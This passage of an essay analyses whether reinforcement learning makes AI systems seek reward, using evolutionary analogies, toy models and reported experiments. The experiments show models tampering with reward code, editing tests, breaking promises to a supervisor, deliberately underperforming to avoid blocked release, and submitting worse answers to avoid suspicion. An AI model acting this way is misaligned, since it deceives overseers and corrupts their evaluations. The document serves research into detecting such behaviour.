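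Readers of *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* suggested ways around the obstacle. One reader points to imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows any large thing that keeps moving nearby, and since that is nearly always a parent, the chick learns to recognise its parent. The inborn circuit has to pick out the parent only roughly and briefly, which is why a chick can also imprint on a human or a glider. The same reader thinks familiarity could serve as a rough sign of kinship in people, since the brain devotes more capacity to the individuals it knows best. Another reader suggests that genes could carry a few compressed examples of a tree and, once the brain has developed, select whichever neuron responds to them most strongly.

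Turner answers that imprinting relies on things the animal senses directly, so the circuit never has to find a learned concept. He accepts that schemes like the one with stored examples could work in theory but doubts that they do in practice.

His answer about imprinting may be right about the mechanism, but it is compatible with most of what Sober and Wilson need to show. If crude cues such as a baby's smell and face led a mother to care about this particular child for its own sake, she would have an ultimate desire for its welfare, even though no gene picked out her concept of a child.

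A reviewer of the essay objected that animals had elaborate systems for controlling hunger, fear and mating long before they had a cortex. The cortex receives signals from these systems and learns partly to predict them, so learned ideas are tied to the older systems from the start. Merely thinking about a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon sets off the body's fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this but asked what evidence shows that genes can reach abstract concepts this way.

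Some of the dispute is about words, since what one person calls a "roundabout method" another calls direct specification. One reader proposed avoiding this problem by asking whether a gene could change how people think about seeking power without any other visible effect. Similarly, a gene that affected only parents' concern for their children would show that selection can act on that concern separately, however indirectly. The reader admits it would be hard to verify that a gene had no other effects.

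### What changes if love is learned

If genes can't install the desire, natural selection never compared Sober and Wilson's two parents directly. It compared reward circuits, such as one that makes a baby's smile pleasant and one that doesn't. Each parent's desires then grew out of her own experience. A human life would then resemble a training run. One reader of Turner's essay argued that if evolution could steer people towards their values without access to their concepts, developers can probably steer an AI without understanding its mind.

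But that conclusion assumes that parents want their children's welfare for its own sake. Sober and Wilson's argument was supposed to show this, but it can't if the two motives were never both present for selection to act on. Anyone who uses parental love as evidence about reinforcement learning therefore needs another argument for that assumption.

Pleasure may also have been easier for genes to influence than a child's welfare, because genes build the circuits that produce pleasure. Under Sober and Wilson's criterion of availability, this would support hedonism only weakly, because a brain that repeats whatever felt good doesn't necessarily want the feeling.

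Training can change a concept's influence without first locating the concept, because the gradient covers every weight in the network. If a language model already has concepts of working code and of its grader, an update can strengthen the influence of either on what it writes. Changing weights directly therefore doesn't inherently favour the motive to produce working code or the motive to satisfy the grader. It does remove an obstacle that kept humans from evolving a desire for genetic fitness, and perhaps an inborn desire for their children's welfare. Because training can reinforce either motive, more depends on which one earns more reward.

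### Once a lifetime or every episode

The number of children a parent raises depends on thousands of decisions and a good deal of luck. If parents have one surviving child each on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a motive raises the average by 1%, then comparing 80,000 parents who have the motive with 80,000 who don't would give an expected difference only twice its standard error. If an agent succeeds in about 95% of episodes and can earn 15 more rewards per thousand by anticipating its grader's mistakes, about 1,700 episodes with that anticipation and 1,700 without it would give an equally clear difference. Luck affects natural selection in much the same way, because it can outweigh a weak advantage in a small population.

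Frequent feedback favours motives that closely match what the grader rewards, including what it rewards by mistake, while infrequent feedback lets rough substitutes for fitness survive. Frequent feedback also strengthens narrow drives early in training. For example, a coding agent may repair failing tests in thousands of episodes, and each success can strengthen a drive to repair tests before the agent has gained anything by thinking about its grader.

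More feedback can also make up for unreliable feedback. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO, a common training algorithm, with a grader that makes random errors. In their model, the direction of training depends on the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If tests pass 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.6. Training moves towards correct answers as long as the difference is positive, with the errors mainly slowing it down, and towards wrong answers if it is negative. The researchers found the same reversal at zero when they trained a small language model to write Python programs.

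In this model, every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. If the tests always accept one recognisable kind of wrong program but accept correct programs only 90% of the time, training will favour that wrong kind, even though the tests are still informative overall.

Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection, since patterns with above-average fitness spread in both. But their equations also reveal an important difference. If $p$ is the share of a trait or a pattern of thought, and $g$ is its constant advantage, then in the simplest case

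$$\text{selection: } \frac{dp}{dt} = g\,p(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{training: } \frac{dp}{dt} = g\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

In a large population, every carrier of a useful gene leaves extra offspring, even when carriers are rare. In reinforcement learning, a rare pattern of thought is strengthened only in the few episodes where it occurs, and while it is rare, each change in the weights has little effect on its probability. When that probability, $p$, is 0.1%, the extra factor makes growth about a thousand times slower for the same advantage. Training therefore responds weakly to motives the agent rarely acts on and favours those that pretraining has made common, even though it may get feedback millions of times more often than natural selection does.

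Selection once a generation can also preserve variety that training would remove. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine a lineage of copies of one agent, all facing the same choice between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. Only copies that make the rewarded choice reproduce.

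A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. If each successful copy leaves three copies, this lineage grows by a factor of about 1.82 per generation in the long run. A lineage with 95% choosing the task and 5% choosing conduct grows by a factor of only 1.58, although its members succeed 77% of the time.

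A policy gradient follows average reward, so it would push the agent towards always choosing the task. Natural selection can favour keeping several motives where whole populations share the same risks, which supports Sober and Wilson's pluralism, but this argument doesn't carry over to training. The example is extreme, since a single bad choice leaves a copy with no descendants, and Brennan and colleagues note that the best division can change under other conditions. The example fits developers' choices between models better than updates to one model, because a developer may withdraw every copy of a model if they all make the same serious mistake.

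### A toy model of varied training

Looking after a child involves many different tasks, but a language model may learn to prove theorems, repair software and write poems in the same training run. The March 2026 essay *Physics of RL* puts forward the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, an agent that reasons about reward in a share $p$ of its attempts, and relies on local skills in the rest, has an expected reward in one environment of

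$$R = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$$

where $s_R$ and $s_L$ are the average rewards for the two kinds of attempt, and $s_R - s_L$ is the skill gap. Whichever kind of attempt scores better becomes more common. Each skill also improves with use, up to the same maximum, and its learnability is how quickly it does so. Transfer is the amount by which a change in one environment carries over to another. It applies separately to the habit of thinking about reward, to skill at doing so, and to local skills.

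Variety in training environments matters because the habit of asking what the grader will reward may transfer between environments differently from skills specific to one of them. As variety increases, more environments can reinforce the habit, while each local skill may have to improve mostly on its own.

In a simplified version of the model, the skill gap $g$ stays fixed and the log-odds of reward-seeking rise at a rate equal to the gap:

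$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + g\,t$$

Suppose the agent starts by reasoning about reward in 0.1% of attempts, and the gap is 0.1. The log-odds start at about −6.9 and take about 69 units of time to reach zero, which is a share of 50%. If transfer from other environments doubles the rate, this takes about 35 units.

A fixed gap is a reasonable assumption once the agent has stopped improving at each way of working. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses such a stage, in which only the mix of strategies still changes. Earlier in training, local skills improve and the gap may close. Suppose it halves every 20 units. The log-odds rise by only about 2.9 in total, and reward-seeking never exceeds 2% of attempts. If transfer triples the rate, the log-odds rise by about 8.7 and reward-seeking ends up at 85% of attempts. If each additional environment raises the rate by 1% of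 its original value, about 140 additional environments are enough for reward-seeking to reach 50%.

These figures assume that reward-seeking grows the way a gene does. The table compares that growth with growth under the slower policy-gradient rule, for a fixed gap of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1.

| Share of attempts that start with reasoning about reward | Time to reach 50% if log-odds rise steadily | Time to reach 50% under the policy-gradient rule |
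|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 1,080 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 10,100 |
| 0.01% | 92 | 100,000 |

Transfer that doubles the rate still halves each of these times. But the starting share of reasoning about reward matters far more under the policy-gradient rule, because an agent that starts with a tenth as much needs about ten times as long. In the *Physics of RL* simulations, each tenfold drop in the starting share multiplied the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor. The absolute numbers mean little, because the author adjusted the simulations' scale to keep them manageable.

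Even if the hypothesis is right, reward-seeking is only one of the general motives that variety favours. Most tasks for language models come with instructions, so a desire to follow instructions could transfer just as widely. Training would favour reward-seeking over this desire only where the grader rewards something other than following the instructions. The hypothesis also doesn't clearly distinguish machines from people. Pleasure accompanies eating, resting, playing and looking after children, so if variety favours a motive that applies to every activity, it should have favoured a desire for pleasure in people too.

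Training on many tasks may also fail to produce one motive for all of them. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on mixtures of two kinds of mathematical problem, using models that could already use more than one pattern of reasoning. Training led the models to use the best pattern for each problem. When one kind of problem made up 90% of the mixture, its pattern became much more common, but only because that kind of problem came up more often. A model that can match patterns to problems could keep a separate drive for each kind of task.

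Barzdukas and colleagues built a model for which more varied training doesn't lead to wider competence. They used six sets of questions, and after training on any three, the model refused to answer the other three. As with Alice and Bob, reinforcement learning selected a policy the model already had, one that worked only on the three training sets. They designed the model to behave this way, so the result shows only that the failure is possible. But the toy model's prediction holds only if transfer between environments is positive, and here it was negative.

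### The cost of thinking about the grader

A penalty on long answers can cancel a small advantage from reasoning about reward, and it slows the spread of reward-seeking even when the advantage is larger. In the simplified model, the penalty is subtracted from the skill gap. With a gap of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.02, reward-seeking takes 86 units to grow from 0.1% to 50%, instead of 69. *Physics of RL* sets such penalties aside and assumes a sufficiently intelligent model whose reward is easy enough to work out.

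Skills also take up capacity in a network, and one reader pointed out that this could support either side of the argument. If each local skill takes 1 unit of capacity and reasoning about reward takes 20, reasoning about reward saves capacity when it can replace more than 20 local skills. But if the agent still needs all its local skills to earn the reward, those 20 units would be better used to improve them. Coding looks more like this second case, because an agent can know that the grader runs a set of tests without knowing how to write a program that passes them.

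Narrow drives can avoid much of the work of reasoning about reward, even when the aim is to cheat. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. It can earn reward this way without ever reasoning about how its reward is produced. Such a drive is quick to use and may be quick to learn. A commenter on the toy model adds that narrow drives might make the best strategies easier to notice, which would make these drives more learnable than reasoning about reward.

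Nobody has measured these quantities in a real training run. *Physics of RL* describes testing the model on existing runs as hopelessly difficult, and proposes building simpler cases instead. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about reward gives a language model an advantage, and first train the language model to reason about reward often enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce it. They would then train it on one environment at a time, and check whether a larger skill gap makes reward-seeking spread faster and whether reward-seeking transfers better than local skills do. Finally, they would train it on several environments together. If the hypothesis is right, reward-seeking should then take over from a lower starting share than it needs in a single environment.

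## What tests of trained models have found

A reward-seeker and an agent that values outcomes behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so experimenters can't tell from high scores on ordinary tasks which one training has produced. They need a situation in which the two would act differently. If they are testing a language model, they also have to keep it from detecting the test, because a reward-seeker that detects it may do whatever it predicts the testers want to see.

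### Agents that ran past the coin

The early experiments used small agents that had no concept of tests or graders. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies.

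The agent had learned to pursue a different outcome from the one its designers wanted. It ran past the only reward in the game, which supports Turner's claim that a trained agent is not by definition a reward-seeker. An agent that expected its reward at the right-hand end would have done the same, but this agent's only input was the pixels on the screen, so there is little reason to think it expected reward at all.

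The experiment also bears on Sober and Wilson's condition that an outcome and its correlate must sometimes occur separately during selection. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent seek them anywhere.

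Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze, where it could appear anywhere within a region around the top right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, although the corner was by then an imperfect guide to where the cheese was. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave a reward. The agent was trained in mazes where keys were scarce, then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The agent seems to have come to pursue keys for their own sake, though they had been useful only for opening chests.

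### A chance to rewrite the reward

None of these agents could have changed its own reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested a language model that could. They first trained it on tasks it could game in progressively worse ways, from flattering users to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then put it in a setting where it could edit the code that computed its reward.

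Turner cites this experiment as his main evidence and says the model tampered in 8 of 33,000 trials, but the paper reports that it overwrote its reward in 45 of 32,768. In seven of those 45, it also edited the tests that might have exposed the change. Both counts are below 0.2%, so Turner is right that the model hardly ever tampered, even after training that pushed it in that direction.

A model can seek reward without tampering, by choosing whatever it expects the grader to like. A model that never thinks of editing its reward function, or that expects the edit to be noticed, would pass a tampering test regardless of its motive.

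### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published a study of this subtler kind of reward-seeking, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues asked whether a model would act differently if it believed that its grader rewarded something else. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. The grader may be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor that watches the model at work.

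To change these beliefs, the researchers finetuned models (trained them further) on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals, that treated a false claim as fact. The documents described what somebody rewarded or preferred, but never showed an AI acting on this, because the model might simply have copied the AI's behavior.

The first version of their method, which described one authority at a time, failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that an EU regulation required list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, it concluded that the leadership must want to comply and started writing them. A model that adopts its grader's favourite style might likewise be assuming that its users share the grader's taste.

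The researchers therefore gave each model two authorities with opposite preferences. One copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops, the longer way of doing the same thing. A second copy learns the reverse. If $f$ is a style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other authority, the measurement is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is the share of programs written in style $f$. Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is then 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that cared only about its users would have a negative gap, and one that wrote by habit would have a gap of zero.

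Højmark and colleagues used three coding style choices that don't affect whether a program works: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The authorities were an OpenAI grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, a control that the model had little reason to follow. There were about 4,600 documents for each combination of authority and preference.

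To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time, and the copy trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points between the grader and users. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had leaned further that way, so training had shifted it towards users, but not far enough to reverse the lean. A change in the gap between two versions of a model is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap in one version.

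### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues mainly studied four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 its reasoning abilities, all saved before any safety training. They finetuned 36 versions of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, every style and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over these tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the other authority was the users, the leadership or EU law. The researchers estimated the probability of an increase at 1.000 in all three cases. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. If the later checkpoints had become more likely to follow any authority they had read about, these gaps should have grown too. On programming tasks that came with an ethical dilemma, however, the gap between the grader and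 users probably shrank.

The researchers also tested honesty, which matters more than the choice of quotation marks. In one scenario, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but a supervisor will grant it the necessary rights only if it promises never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

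| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that only wanted to finish the task would have broken the promise under both beliefs. A model that wanted to do as OpenAI's leadership wished would have broken it more often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, because the leadership then wanted the task finished. In both cases, the late checkpoint did the opposite of what the leadership wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second scenario, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

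The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke the promise less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets discuss honesty at length.

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint states that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then discusses how its responses are usually graded, makes the promise and uses the tool. This is much more direct evidence than a model hardcoding the answers to a test, since the model's reasoning covered both the leadership's preference and the grader's, and it followed the grader's.

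### Rival explanations

The late checkpoint recalls the documents more often than the early one, so the gap might have grown only because the early checkpoint often failed to recall them. Højmark and colleagues checked this by keeping only the responses in which the model's written reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each comparison with the grader. But the filter kept few responses. On the ten sets of tasks that the researchers had added to their original four, it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses.

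The increase did not depend on longer reasoning, on the scale used to measure the gap, or on whether garbled answers were counted. Both checkpoints answered direct questions about the documents accurately. The late checkpoint rated the documents as somewhat less realistic, but the drop was about the same for every authority.

The coding-style experiment gives the model two opposed preferences, but this rules out the assumption that users share the grader's taste only if the model considers both as it works. In the o3 checkpoints' written reasoning, the grader's preferences appeared far more than anyone else's, which were almost never mentioned. A model that considers only the grader's preference for single quotation marks may still treat it as everyone's preference. The honesty transcript doesn't have this problem, so that experiment is more persuasive.

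Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the conflict in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. Both checkpoints tended to favour the grader, but the late one did not do so consistently more than the early one. When the conflict was in the user's message, the gap against users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap against the leadership went from 50 to 48. When the conflict was in the developer's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. The researchers attribute the lack of a consistent increase to the late checkpoint's tendency to reason about the purpose of a test, and add that it had become worse at following instructions in general.

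That may be right, but they expected reward-seeking to increase, and they trust the method that showed an increase. They also say they had to revise the documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably. We would learn a good deal if an independent team repeated the experiment on another company's training run, since all the evidence of an increase comes from a single run of one model.

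### Models that had learned to cheat

Redwood Research had separately trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the unit tests. Both models learned to pass by editing the test files. As another check, Højmark and colleagues measured how closely each model's use of list comprehensions followed the grader's supposed preference, before and after the model learned to cheat. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

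This result helps separate reward-seeking from the narrower drives that Mallen and Shlegeris call kludges. A drive only to edit test files would give a model no reason to match the list style its grader prefers, and the documents never mentioned editing tests. Training on faulty graders seems to have strengthened a much more general drive in gpt-oss-120b. Kimi's small increase suggests that it mostly learned a narrow drive. Redwood had the same impression during training, when gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly.

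The comparison also fits the break-even condition. When a model can edit its tests, the grading errors are completely predictable, so reasoning about the grader gives the model a large advantage.

### What models write about oversight

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined the same o3 training run for metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story a task presents, as when a player of a board game uses knowledge that their character could not have. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code is metagaming, whether or not it then does anything wrong.

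Metagaming became more common during o3's capabilities training, in both alignment tests and ordinary tests of ability. In the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not yet trained it on such tasks. Metagaming also increased in a scenario where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

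Over the same period, successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training tasks, so thoughts about the grader seem to have spread without many successful cheats to reinforce them. They may have spread because they helped the model work out what a task required, or they may have accompanied good answers without helping much, but the record doesn't show which.

Safety training had uneven effects. In the scenario about falsifying reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7% between the late checkpoint and the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would stop the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the model deliberately did badly in 10.8% of responses, up from 1.7%. The large fall in metagaming in the first scenario is hard to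 interpret, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

A companion post, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, describes a simpler test in which the model is asked for one thing and given a hint that the grader rewards another. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It sometimes did so even when the hint was written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, and even when told that following the hint would be misaligned. When told that people would review its reasoning if it followed the hint, it sometimes decided this was a bluff.

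### Awareness inside the network

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a search for thoughts about graders that the models didn't write down. Anthropic measured activity inside the network during training, used a tool to translate it into words, and checked the results with simpler detectors called probes. Unspoken awareness of a grader was common in some coding environments, especially those with easily exploited graders, and it grew over training. It usually looked like a passive belief that somebody would grade the work, but in some cases the model seemed to be acting to satisfy the grader.

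Anthropic then suppressed this awareness by shifting the network's internal activity away from it. The model earned less reward, so the awareness had been affecting its behavior. But the changes were mostly superficial. The model dropped certain habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, some of which Anthropic didn't think desirable, and it didn't start to misbehave seriously.

If the model had behaved well only to please a grader, suppressing its awareness of graders should have made its behaviour much worse. The effect was modest, which counts against the idea that reward was this model's main motive, though the intervention may have removed only part of the awareness. The awareness was also weaker in ordinary use than in training. When Anthropic made training tasks look more like ordinary use, some of the same habits changed a good deal while awareness of the grader fell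 only modestly, so something else must also influence those habits.

The o3 checkpoints seem to have depended on their beliefs about the grader far more than this. However, those checkpoints had no safety training, and the two companies measured different things. Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed its grader wanted, whereas Anthropic made the model think about its grader less.

### Reward for its own sake, or as a means

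Højmark and colleagues say that their definition covers both a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it to protect some other goal. Both would change their behaviour when they learned that the grader rewarded something new. The late checkpoint's broken promises are therefore compatible with either a desire for reward or scheming. They are also compatible with a model that treats the grader as the best available evidence of what it is supposed to do, although such a model would have to discount the documents' statements about OpenAI's leadership.

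Readers of the toy environment post disagreed about the o3 checkpoint's motive. One argued that only a model that cared about reward on the current episode would cheat so openly, because a schemer would avoid giving itself away. The reply was that the checkpoint had not been through safety training, so it had no particular reason to think that open cheating would have bad consequences for it. A model that first sought reward for some further purpose might also have come to seek it out of habit, without thinking about that purpose.

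Redwood Research proposes honest tests for detecting reward-seekers, but they would be hard to use on the late checkpoint. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that almost any prompt related to reward leads this checkpoint to speculate at length about what the testers really want, so the results can be interpreted in almost any way. The reply about open cheating is persuasive for a model at this stage of training, but it doesn't establish the model's motive.

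### Turner's criteria

The first of Turner's two forecasting questions sets three conditions that a published result must meet before he would count his prediction as wrong.

One is that the system chooses higher reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks. The experiments on coding style don't test this, because the program works with either kind of quotation mark. The promise experiment comes closer. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it avoided the tool in 91% of runs, leaving the task undone. But it could have done so because it had made a promise, whatever the grader rewarded, and the researchers used only two scenarios of this kind. The toy environment presents the choice more clearly, but it is a single artificial task.

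The behaviour must also come from standard reinforcement learning, not from an instruction to maximise reward or training on examples of reward-seeking. The o3 checkpoints probably meet this condition. The documents described graders at length, which may have encouraged the model to reason about graders, but the early and late checkpoints were given the same documents and responded very differently.

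Finally, the system must try to influence the reward signal, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Choosing a style that the grader likes doesn't do this, and neither does breaking a promise, which deceives a supervisor who doesn't assign the reward. Redwood's models come closest to meeting this condition, since they learned to edit the tests that determined their reward. But after training on the documents, gpt-oss-120b edited the test file in only 2% of runs in the coding environment where it had learned to cheat, and Kimi K2.5 in 13%. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This was an attempt to deceive a grader, but a single incident can't show whether a model does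 this reliably.

None of these systems meets all three conditions, so none refutes Turner's prediction. The last condition makes the prediction easier to defend than the title of his 2022 essay suggests. A model that always chose what its grader would reward over what its developers wanted would not refute it, as long as the model never tampered with the reward signal.

His second question, about ruling out the stereotype of the reward-hungry AI as the cause, arises only if the answer to the first is yes. He would accept any of three kinds of evidence: the same result in a model that has never read about AI, a result that persists after researchers remove the stereotype, or a credible analysis that traces the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone. Nobody has yet run the first two tests on the o3 checkpoints. There is a little evidence of the third kind, because all four checkpoints shared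 the same pretraining and the later ones followed the grader more. The stereotype alone can't explain that increase, but reinforcement learning may have caused it by strengthening the stereotype.
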